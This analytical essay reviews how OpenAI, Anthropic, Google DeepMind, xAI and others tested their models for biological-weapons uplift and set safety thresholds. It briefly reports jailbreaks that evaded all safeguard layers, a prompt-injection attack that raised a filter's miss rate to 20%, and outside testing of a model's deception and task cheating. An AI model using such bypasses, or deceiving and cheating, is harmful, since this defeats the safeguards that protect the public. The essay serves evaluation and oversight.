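The helpful-only version of GPT-5 scored lower than the normal version on four of these five tests, including almost 11 points lower on the pathogen test. GPT-5 rarely refused these questions, so removing refusals could do little to raise its scores, and the extra training may have made the model less capable. A developer that tests only a helpful-only version could therefore underestimate the abilities of the model it releases.

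On longer tasks, SecureBio compared the helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and o3, because the protected GPT-5 refused every prompt. The two scored almost the same on designing plasmids (small rings of DNA) for virology, with 0.825 for GPT-5 and 0.830 for o3. GPT-5 scored lower than o3 on programming a laboratory robot (0.15 against 0.22) and higher on a DNA design task that also involved evading screening (0.58 against 0.49).

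OpenAI's own tests didn't show a jump either. o3 still had the highest score on the tacit knowledge questions, and ChatGPT agent had the highest on ProtocolQA. For the virology questions, OpenAI switched to SecureBio's select-all format and its lower expert baseline. OpenAI also introduced TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether models can find errors in 52 laboratory protocols that scientists had used and that are not available online. GPT-5 scored one percentage point higher than o3 on it. OpenAI published an indicative threshold for this test, the 36.4% scored by the 80th-percentile expert, which it had not done for any of o3's biology tests.

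The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute also evaluated GPT-5's biological abilities. OpenAI published some of the UK institute's findings on the safeguards, but it did not publish either body's results on what the model could do.

### Whether the change confirms the April warning

GPT-5 scores about the same as o3, so if OpenAI could not rule out a dangerous ability in GPT-5, it is hard to see how it had ruled one out in o3. In *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, published a week after the agent's release, Stein-Perlman repeated his complaint that o3's rating was unexplained. OpenAI's reasoning about the agent strengthens his case, because it allows that a series of small steps may have taken a model over the threshold but does not show that this happened after o3. This supports the outsiders' complaint that the April rating was too confident, but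 it does not establish that o3 was High, since OpenAI did not claim that even GPT-5 was.

OpenAI can point to its own forecast, which it first made two months before the VCT came out. But OpenAI also made the decision that seemed to fulfil the forecast, so that decision is weak evidence that the forecast was right. The forecast was that models would reach High, yet in August OpenAI still described GPT-5 as "on the cusp", the phrase it had used in February. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card made the stronger claim that the biology evaluations of that model, which OpenAI had trained further for life-science research, "met our threshold for High capability". But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* still refers to "treating" two general-purpose models as High.

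Added tools can't explain both of OpenAI's decisions to treat ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High. Tools may have made ChatGPT agent more dangerous. SecureBio found that the agent improved where searching mattered, and reported that it was better than o3 at identifying practical ways to cause harm. But deep research could already search the web in February, and OpenAI rated it Medium. OpenAI then treated GPT-5 as High even though it showed no comparable gain over o3.

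I would not need any of these explanations to account for the timing, because the safeguards were also ready by July.

OpenAI had been running early versions of these protections on o3 and using that experience to improve its filters and human review. Once the protections existed, treating a borderline model as High was much less of a burden for the company. This is an inference, but it matches the reason OpenAI gave for treating GPT-5 as High.

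A laboratory trial could test the rival explanations. Researchers would give novices harmless tasks and one of three systems: o3 alone, o3 with the agent's tools, or GPT-5, all without refusals. They would compare each group with people limited to tools available in 2021. Meaningful uplift from o3 alone would show that the outsiders were right early. If o3 helped only with the agent's tools, the tools would be the likely cause. If GPT-5 helped and o3 did not in either form, the result would best support OpenAI's forecast. OpenAI said in June that it was investing in laboratory studies with novices, but neither system card reports one.

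Only OpenAI's internal records, not such a trial, could show why it made its decision. OpenAI does not credit the VCT in any of its published explanations. The June warning does not mention the test, and the agent's card lists it among SecureBio's evaluations but reports no gain on it. SecureBio may have influenced OpenAI in other ways. Its experts helped review OpenAI's account of how an attacker might use a model, and OpenAI had long been using SecureBio's virology questions. SecureBio's work may therefore have influenced the February forecast, which cites OpenAI's biology evaluations in general, even though the forecast came before the VCT.

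### What the designation changed

Stein-Perlman noted that this was the first time OpenAI's case for releasing a model depended on its safeguards. The company had to produce a Safeguards Report and published a summary of it. It trained ChatGPT agent to refuse help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions for research with both medical and harmful uses. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second AI model then allowed or blocked the answer. OpenAI applied this system to all of the agent's traffic, banned users who sought help with biological threats, and invited selected researchers to look for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's protections).

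On a set of difficult examples, the second model caught 84% of the content it should have blocked. Heidecke had told Axios in June that even 99% would not be enough and that the company needed "near perfection". The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI built the set partly from attacks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor, and an attacker would also have to get past the model's training. But OpenAI also assumed in its case that an attacker would need weeks or months of use, giving the company time to notice. Stein-Perlman doubted that bans would stop people who could open several accounts.

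The UK AI Security Institute found seven jailbreaks that worked across the agent's protections, and OpenAI patched them all. With GPT-5, the institute found one that evaded every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card. GPT-5 was also the first model treated as High that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies build products on its models. OpenAI asked those companies to label each user so that it could block one person without cutting off a whole product.

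*Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. Stein-Perlman was less satisfied with the protections against theft and found it unclear whether OpenAI was even claiming to meet its own High standard for security.

OpenAI did not extend the precaution to o3. In June it had repeated that o3 was below High, and neither the July card nor the August card revised that rating, although the August card lists o3 among the models still in use. The early safeguards did give o3 some protection. Against difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, training alone kept 83% of o3's answers safe and 92% of GPT-5's. Users in August 2025 thus had access to two models with nearly the same virology score, but OpenAI had published a case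 that its safeguards were sufficient for GPT-5 and no such case for o3.

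## Claude Opus 4 and Epoch AI's review of biological risk tests

In May 2025, a month after OpenAI placed o3 below High, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had not established that the model met the threshold for them but could not clearly rule this out. In a June review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined the published tests behind that decision and the tests published by seven other developers. They found no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified.

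### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must strengthen its safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic therefore can't keep a model at the lower level of safeguards just because no one has proved it dangerous. Anthropic doesn't put a number on "sufficiently far", so it still has to use judgment.

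The test results were only part of Anthropic's reason for giving Claude Opus 4 stronger protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous leading model, the company planned to give its next most advanced model these protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start finding their faults. OpenAI gave almost the same reason for its treatment of GPT-5 in August 2025.

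The tests affected which models got ASL-3 protections. Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 but released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 alongside it under ASL-2, the existing baseline. It said it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 because the model had clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on key tests. It also said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

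The longer report words the threshold in two ways. A footnote refers to significant help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, while the main text refers to people who create or obtain weapons and also deploy them. A model that helps a great deal with one stage and fails at another, as Opus 4 did in its tests, could meet the footnote's wording but not the main text's.

### The results and Anthropic's own lines

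Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models covers ten biology evaluations, three of which concern the higher ASL-4 threshold. Six of the other seven have a stated level that a model must reach before the result counts as a warning.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Sonnet 4 (ASL-2) | Claude Opus 4 (ASL-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition trial with people | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant extra risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
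| Long-form virology, task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| SecureBio's virology questions (VCT) | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Evading DNA screening | A complete, viable design that evades several screening methods | Not met | Not met |
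| LAB-Bench, four sets of questions | Human level on all four | Near human level on three | Human level on three |

The acquisition trial came closest to testing the threshold because it measured what people could do with the model. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic chose the internet as the baseline because it is the easiest alternative to use. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

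The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing the assisted score by the internet score, which gives 2.53× for Opus 4. Participants in every group made critical failures.

Opus 4 was therefore only slightly under the 2.8× uplift that Anthropic considered acceptable. With the internet group at 25%, an uplift of 2.8× corresponds to a score of 70%, seven points above the Opus 4 group's average. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points on that average. Another group of eight or ten people could easily have exceeded the threshold, so it was reasonable for Anthropic to say that the trial did not rule out ASL-3.

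The 5× threshold makes less sense. Ho and Berg point out that five times 25% is 125%. If a plan can score no more than 100%, the uplift in this trial could never have exceeded 4×. Anthropic also gives an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. Ho and Berg suggest that it may be the gain divided by the assisted group's score, which equals 0.8 at 5× and so would also require a score of 125%. If it is simply the difference between the two scores, the assisted group would have needed 105%.

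Anthropic may have taken the 5× figure from its analysis of real attacks. In a real attack, an amateur's chance of success without help may be low enough to rise fivefold. Anthropic says it "adopted a similar uplift threshold" for the written trial, although it considered such trials much weaker proxies for real attacks. Even if so, the threshold could not have triggered a warning in this trial.

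The long-form virology tasks gave the most worrying result. SecureBio, Deloitte and another contractor, Signature Science, helped develop them. The tasks require an AI system to work through acquiring a pathogen, including designing the workflow and laboratory protocols. On one of the two tasks, Opus 4 scored above the threshold at which Anthropic would rule in ASL-3. Anthropic said only that the results raised its level of concern. Its caution is understandable, because both scores are the best of five attempts, and the second task's score is also the highest across several versions of the model. An amateur who can't tell a good answer from a bad one would not reliably get results that good.

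Anthropic ran the VCT in its select-all format and gave the models ten worked examples. Opus 4 did slightly better than Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 did worse than both. All three beat the average virologist. Anthropic had already released Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2, so beating the average virologist did not trigger ASL-3 by itself, and the VCT results can't explain why Anthropic treated Opus 4 differently.

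Anthropic called the VCT saturated because its models had passed the human baseline. Ho and Berg think the label was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was o3's 43.8%. Anthropic seems to have meant that the test could no longer reassure anyone through a low score, which was true of these models, but it could still show which model was better and whether the next one had improved.

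Other results suggested that Opus 4 was below the threshold. On the weapons knowledge questions, it did slightly worse than two older Claude models, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. In the DNA screening test, the models' designs either assembled correctly or evaded screening, but none did both. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning the models and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but they also found errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding.

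Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections. The model fell clearly below the threshold for ruling out the danger on four of six computational biology tasks, and an outside expert found it about as useful as Sonnet 3.7 for designing novel weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that Anthropic's policy did not publicly define ASL-4, although the company had promised in 2023 to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The objection is fair regarding the protections, because readers could not know what ASL-4 would require. It is weaker against the finding about the model's ability, because Anthropic did say it was testing whether the model could substantially help experts develop novel weapons.

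### What Epoch AI's reviewers found

Ho and Berg read what eight developers had published and ran no tests of their own, so their review checks the developers' reasoning from test scores to risk ratings. Four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not said whether they had run biology tests on their models. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 but gave hardly any details, so the review mostly compared Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

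The reviewers found that benchmarks, meaning closed questions that a computer can grade, made up four of the ten biology evaluations for Opus 4 (40%), two of the four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (50%), and four of the five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (80%). With so few tests, one more or less would change these percentages a good deal. The developers differed more in what their other tests covered. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI had run one with GPT-4 but had not reported one for o3.

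Of the three most common public benchmarks, Ho and Berg considered the VCT by far the most informative, because it covers practical knowledge relevant to making animal pathogens. LAB-Bench, the FutureHouse collection that includes ProtocolQA, seemed more artificial to them, and an attacker could look up the correct version of a faulty protocol. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy often seemed to them like a science quiz.

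In early 2023 models mostly scored below experts on the public biology benchmarks, but by 2025 they clearly scored above experts. Ho and Berg could not tell whether this meant that some amateurs were just becoming able to make weapons with AI help or that the benchmarks predict real ability badly. In their discussion they call the public benchmarks "essentially entirely saturated", which overlooks the exception they had made for the VCT. Two of the people they thank for comments, Donoughe and Jasper Götting, worked on that test, but Ho and Berg give good reasons for preferring it.

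Anthropic described most of the other evaluations in too little detail for outsiders to interpret them. It did not publish the marking scheme for its acquisition trial or the highest possible score. Ho and Berg accept that publishing a marking scheme for weapons plans could itself be dangerous, but they doubt that this explains every omission, since knowing the range of possible scores would not help an attacker. Anthropic had still disclosed more than its competitors. Ho and Berg found no clear thresholds for individual tests at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, so outsiders could not check whether those companies' thresholds were possible to reach.

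The published tests also did little to address the objections of the strongest sceptics, who argue that an amateur would lack hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg thought these objections had some validity, but noted that many people already have access to such laboratories. The tests did cover a fair share of the process before the laboratory work. Ho and Berg concluded that the danger was plausible and hard to rule out.

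### Why the evidence could be weak and the precaution justified

Ho and Berg's two conclusions, that danger is "not shown" and that it is "not ruled out", are compatible. Both are true when the evidence is too weak to establish either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe.

An example with invented numbers shows how good test results can put a model in this position. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model could really help amateurs make a weapon. If it could, it would pass the written tests 95% of the time, but if it could not, it might still pass half the time because the tests leave out the laboratory work.

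| Result | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Before the tests | 10% |
| The model fails | About 1% |
| The model passes | About 17% |

If a model fails the tests, its developer can say with some confidence that it has ruled out the danger. A model that passes is still probably harmless, but the developer can no longer dismiss the risk. Anthropic described this change when it said it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, though it had done so for every previous model.

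Whether a 17% chance justifies precautions depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Anthropic expected its filters to need a moderate amount of extra computing and to block some legitimate requests. Leaving them off a dangerous model could lead to a mass-casualty attack. Because that mistake would be so much worse, it makes sense to take precautions well before the danger is proven.

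Under this approach, the precaution may be very hard to reverse, because written tests can't show that a model is below the threshold once it passes them, and a laboratory trial is slow and expensive. Anthropic had funded longer studies of laboratory skill, and admitted in the system card that it did not know how uplift in its evaluations translated into real help.

### Whether the models or the burden of proof differed

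In spring 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reached different decisions despite having similar thresholds and evidence. Both companies' models beat virologists at troubleshooting but fell short of experts on some other tests.

The difference in the burden of proof seems large enough to explain this. Anthropic's rule would have required stronger protections for o3, because a model "on the cusp", as OpenAI described it, is not sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 passed the threshold, so a company that waits for positive evidence could have rated it below. This second conclusion is less certain, because OpenAI never published the rule it applied to o3.

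Opus 4 may also have been more dangerous than o3 in ways that only Anthropic measured. Some of Anthropic's outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini, OpenAI's smaller model, broadly as capable as Opus 4, but they note that nobody knew how it would have done in the acquisition trial. It is also unknown how o3 would have done in that trial.

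The available virology scores do not suggest a large difference. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, an online collection of results, lists VCT scores of 43% for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's August 2025 update to Opus 4, and 44% for o3. Refusals make comparison harder on two of SecureBio's other biology tests. SecureBio reports that Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, but that both had higher refusal-corrected scores than a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. Opus 4's result would be impressive for a year-old model, unless the questions it answered were easier than the ones it refused.

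Anthropic did not apply its own rule very strictly either. Sonnet 4 beat the expert average on the VCT and scored between the two thresholds on both long-form tasks, where Anthropic said a model needs further evaluation. Anthropic still concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, partly because it showed lower uplift in the acquisition trial, although that trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. Anthropic's separation of Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 is explained by measured differences between the models. The burden of proof better explains why Opus 4 and o3 were treated differently, though only running o3 through the same trial could have settled the question.

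### Later Claude models

Anthropic's ratings have changed much more since then than its models' published VCT scores. TakeoverBench lists scores of 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. The latter is only four points above o3's score from seven months earlier. The testers may not have prompted all these models in the same way, so small differences between the scores mean little, but every score is about twice the virologists' average.

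By November 2025, Anthropic had turned most of its attention to the next threshold, ASL-4. Its listed biology evaluations for Opus 4.5 no longer include the acquisition trial or the weapons knowledge questions, but they do include a virology trial and two rounds of expert testing aimed at ASL-4, one of them with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 to put less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

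Anthropic also became more direct about known weapons, which its CB-1 threshold covers. In July 2026, it said it was treating Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and in September it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 did have them. In its October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully help people develop such weapons, as quoted in *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The filing is weaker evidence than the system card because a company has good legal reasons to describe every risk to investors. None of these statements shows that Opus 4 had already crossed the threshold, because the newer models are more capable.

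A rating also does not protect anyone unless the safeguards are running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the filters were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors, a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Outside benchmarking of the public product would not have found the gap.

Claude models with the same CB-1 rating now have biology safeguards of different strengths. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi asks why Claude Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic offers to everyone, needs stronger biology filters than Opus 5, given how well Opus 5 does at virology. Anthropic says that Opus 5 wastes effort checking its own work and misjudges how much a task requires. Thezvi replies that a competent user would correct both problems. They disagree about elicitation, because Anthropic's case depends on how well people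 use the model.

Anthropic divides access to its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same way. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations must apply to use Mythos, while Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

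Its evidence included a trial in which teams of experts had 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems. In the scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

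Thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that these results don't put the model over CB-2, but complains that Anthropic never says how much higher they would have to be. This matters in practice because the time saved had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, written about Mythos 5.1, urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups and to run larger trials with people. As far as its reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated CB-2 test in May 2026. The VCT can't fill this gap because it covers only standard methods.

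## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok: the same test behind different safety conclusions

Google DeepMind and xAI also ran versions of the VCT on their 2025 models. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached its danger threshold in biology, while xAI concluded that Grok 4 far exceeded human experts in biology but that its safeguards kept the overall risk low. SecureBio's score for Gemini does not contradict Google's finding, though Google published little of its reasoning. xAI reported higher scores for Grok than SecureBio had measured on any model by April 2026, but it left out the details needed to tell whether the scores are comparable.

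### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. It had not published a safety report by 9 April, when Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of promises made to the US government and at an international summit. Later that month, SecureBio reported that Gemini scored 37.6% on the VCT and beat 81% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

In its own report, Google DeepMind found that some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's abilities had increased significantly over earlier Gemini models, but that the model had not reached a critical capability level in any area. As Stein-Perlman complained, the report compared the model's scores only with those of other Gemini models, not with human scores.

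Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added human scores to Google's six results. The model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. As they note, the virology comparison is uneven because Google DeepMind used single-choice questions, while the human average of 22.1% comes from the harder select-all format. The 40% average that OpenAI reported for single-choice questions would have been a fairer baseline. SecureBio scored Gemini and the virologists in the same format, so its comparison avoids this problem.

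A model could do this well on written questions and still give a novice little real help, so Google's conclusion may have been right. But if Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat experts on all six tests, those scores can't have shown that it was below the threshold. Ho and Berg counted only one non-benchmark biology evaluation of the model. Google's conclusion must therefore have depended heavily on that evaluation, or on a judgment about the steps that benchmarks leave out.

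Google DeepMind's position changed within months. That summer it was one of four companies that no longer ruled out dangerous abilities in biology, as Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. By then it had a stronger version of the model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* reports that it scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

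That is a large improvement in general ability, which makes a real change in biology more plausible than it was for GPT-5, which scored about the same as o3. But the evidence is still indirect. Gemini 2.5 Pro already beat most virologists, and Google DeepMind may, like OpenAI, have become less willing to rule out danger when the evidence was uncertain. Testing both Gemini models on biology under the same conditions would help separate these explanations.

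### xAI's limits on scores and on answers

xAI first proposed a limit on test scores. In a draft policy of February 2025, two months before SecureBio published the VCT, xAI (2025) gave 15% as an example of a VCT threshold. Beside it, the company listed the virologists' 22.1% and a score of 35.4% for the best AI models of January 2025.

xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the thresholds, so the 15% probably referred to Grok with its safeguards on. A model able to answer 60% of the questions could meet that limit only by refusing about three-quarters of them. Since the VCT covers standard methods, Grok would then have been of little use to ordinary virologists.

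xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. It reports VCT scores of 60% for the business version and 71% for the consumer version. Both versions also beat the experts on BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, scoring 47% and 44% respectively against the experts' 38.4%.

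xAI called Grok 4's biology "the area of highest concern". It responded with filters on biological weapons topics across all its products, and did the same for chemical weapons. With these and its other safeguards in place, it judged the overall risk of misuse to be low. Unlike OpenAI, xAI came close to crediting the VCT publicly with a change in its safeguards, because the VCT was one of three biology tests behind its decision to add the filters.

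By December, xAI's policy limited what Grok would answer rather than what it could do. xAI (2025) kept the VCT on its list of tests, but made release depend on Grok answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. SecureBio helped write those questions. It and other organisations also worked with xAI to identify the steps that the filters should block, including acquiring dangerous pathogens and growing them in animal cells.

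A high VCT score cannot contradict a release decision made on this basis, because a very capable model passes as long as it refuses. Outsiders would have to test the filters instead. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reports that the input filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions, and 20% when testers added a prompt injection (text meant to override the system's instructions). The first figure is within the limit xAI published in its December policy, but the second is four times that limit. Grok might still have refused some of the questions the filter missed, and it is unclear from the policy whether the limit covers such attacks.

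The filters also make post-release benchmarking harder. Many VCT questions are about growing and handling animal viruses, so a group that asked the public version of Grok these questions would probably trigger the filters unless xAI granted an exemption.

In August 2026 the company, now publishing as SpaceXAI, again made a claim about ability when it placed Grok 4.6 below the safety thresholds in its policy. It did so even though its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives VCT scores of 67.4% for Grok 4.6 and 65.5% for Grok 4.5, both without the production safeguards. The policy, which took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026), refers to thresholds and risk tiers when it explains how the company accepts or rejects a risk, but puts no number on them.

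The February 2025 draft did give an example threshold of 15%, and 67.4% is more than four times that. This does not prove that SpaceXAI broke its own rule, since the 15% was never final and probably applied to a model with safeguards. But outsiders cannot check that Grok 4.6 is "below" a threshold unless they know what the threshold is.

SpaceXAI concluded from the results that Grok 4.6 would give limited practical help to someone already trained. That does not follow from the VCT score alone. If trained virologists get about a fifth of the questions right and Grok gets two-thirds, Grok can give them a lot of useful information. SpaceXAI could argue that this information is harmless or hard to apply, but it makes neither argument alongside the results.

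### The gap between 61% and 52%

Secondary sites list a VCT score of 61.0% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before it answers. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* ranks it first but lists no other model. xAI reports the same score, 0.61, in its own model card. But in April 2026, SecureBio said that the highest score it had measured was 52.0%, from a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Either a Grok model from the previous November was nine points better than every model SecureBio had tested, or xAI and SecureBio had measured different things.

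| Possible cause | What xAI disclosed about Grok 4.1 | How much it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Question subset | Text-only questions | Raised o3's score by 3 points and GPT-5's by 5 in SecureBio's tests |
| Answer format | "Multiple-choice", without specifying single-choice or select-all | o3 scored 15 points higher on single-choice questions, and o1 scored 24 points higher |
| Refusals | Safeguards removed | Should not have lowered Grok's score, but could have lowered the other model's |
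| Elicitation | No details of prompts, tools or number of attempts | Grok 4's two versions differed by 11 points |
| Chance | No margin of error | About 9 or 10 points either way, if xAI used the 101 text questions in the published test |

xAI's disclosures establish only one cause that would raise Grok's score, the question subset. It would probably explain some of the gap but not all of it. xAI could have included the questions with images, because it also ran Grok 4.1 on FigQA, a test of reading scientific figures. Grok 4.1 scored only 34% there, against 77% for humans, so leaving out the images may have helped Grok more than it helped OpenAI's models.

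The answer format matters most, and the evidence about which format xAI used conflicts. xAI cited select-all scores for the VCT in its draft policy and prints the select-all human average of 22% beside Grok 4.1's result, which suggests that it used select-all. But xAI also described Grok 4.1's biology and chemistry results as broadly similar to those of other leading models, which fits single-choice better. Grok 4.1's 61% is well above the 44.8% for o3 and 46.0% for GPT-5 that SecureBio had measured on select-all text questions, and very close to the 59% that o3 had scored on single-choice questions.

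The Grok 4.1 model card does not say whether xAI used single-choice or select-all questions, though one more sentence would have made this clear. If the questions were single-choice, Grok 4.1 was about as good at virology as o3, and the fair human baseline was around 40%. If they were select-all, Grok 4.1 may have been better at virology than any previously reported model.

xAI's next set of results complicates the picture. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, lists Grok 4 at 55% on the VCT instead of 60% and does not explain the change. The other biology scores it repeats for Grok 4 are the same as before. It also no longer describes the questions as text-only.

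The five-point drop is close to the difference between GPT-5's text-only score and its full score, so xAI may have started including the questions with images. On that basis, Grok 4.1 would have scored about 56% on the full test. The remaining four-point gap between that score and SecureBio's 52.0% could easily be due to chance, if xAI used the select-all format.

Grok 4.20's results count against this explanation. It scored 66% on FigQA, which tests figure reading, compared with 29% for Grok 4. It should therefore have done better on any VCT questions with images, but its VCT score was 54%, one point below Grok 4's. xAI may instead have changed its prompts or scoring, or used a revised version of the test.

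The published sources do not show which explanation is right, so the 61% figure does not show that Grok was more dangerous than GPT-5.5, nor does SecureBio's 52.0% show that xAI had exaggerated. Both figures can be correct because SecureBio's statement covered only the models it had measured itself.

### What a reader needs in order to check a score

STREAM is a checklist of what a developer should publish about a chemical or biological benchmark. Its full name is the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, including Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, proposed it in 2025 after consulting people in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

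- **Threat:** which danger the test relates to, what result would indicate that danger or rule it out, and a sample question.
- **Construction:** the number and type of questions, and how the testers scored the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts and tools.
- **Results:** representative scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
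- **Baseline:** how people did and under what conditions, or why a human comparison was unsuitable.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind.

Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28. For example, a multiple-choice test doesn't require a description of human graders. Nineteen criteria applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro's virology result.

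Reed and colleagues checked the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4 against this list. They found that Google DeepMind met at most 5 of the 19 criteria for any test, even counting those it met only in part. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions about biological threats, and Anthropic met at most 11 of 23. All three reports came out before STREAM existed.

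Treating the comparison as a ranking would be somewhat unfair to Google DeepMind. Every criterion counts equally, and only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology score. One analyst initially assessed Google DeepMind's report, although all three analysts then discussed it. Reed and colleagues also chose these reports because they were unusually detailed. They write that some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little to compare.

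None of the three companies gave a sample question for any test, full elicitation details, or a concrete result that would have changed its conclusion. Stein-Perlman criticised the o3 card for the last omission, which also keeps readers from checking Google's judgment on Gemini.

The answer format hid an improvement from o1 to o3 in OpenAI's virology results. Both models scored 59% on single-choice questions, but in SecureBio's select-all format o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format had reached saturation. That may be only part of the reason, because the simplified calculation used earlier for o3 would shrink the nine-point gap only to about seven points. They could identify the problem because OpenAI had specified the format, but nobody can make the same correction for Grok 4.1.

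A complete report can still contain wrong numbers. xAI wrote in its Grok 4 card that it had tested refusals with thousands of harmful requests in several languages. Three months later, it disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card that an error had limited those tests to the English requests. A reader using the STREAM checklist would have credited the original description. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies share details too sensitive to publish with an independent group, which could confirm that the testing followed good practice. Such a review would be more likely to catch this kind of error, especially if the group could rerun some of the tests.

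xAI has given outsiders some access of this kind, though not to check its virology scores. For Grok 4.20, outside testers examined an early version's refusals and its tendency to deceive. For Grok 4.6, they received a version without restrictions and confirmed the company's findings on hacking. In neither card does the company report an outside measurement of what the model can do in biology.

Reflection, another AI company, also reported results only for the VCT's text questions when it released its model Beam in November 2026. It gave a human average for those questions alone, which makes its comparison between model and humans slightly fairer than xAI's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes evaluations by two outside firms, Gray Swan and Irregular, which covered resistance to manipulation, cheating on tasks, and hacking rather than virology.

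Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing. Reflection therefore cannot rely on filters and refusals as xAI does, so Beam's underlying ability matters more to its safety. Outsiders can also measure that ability without Reflection's permission. SecureBio could run the same questions on Beam in both answer formats to separate the effect of the format from the model's knowledge of virology.

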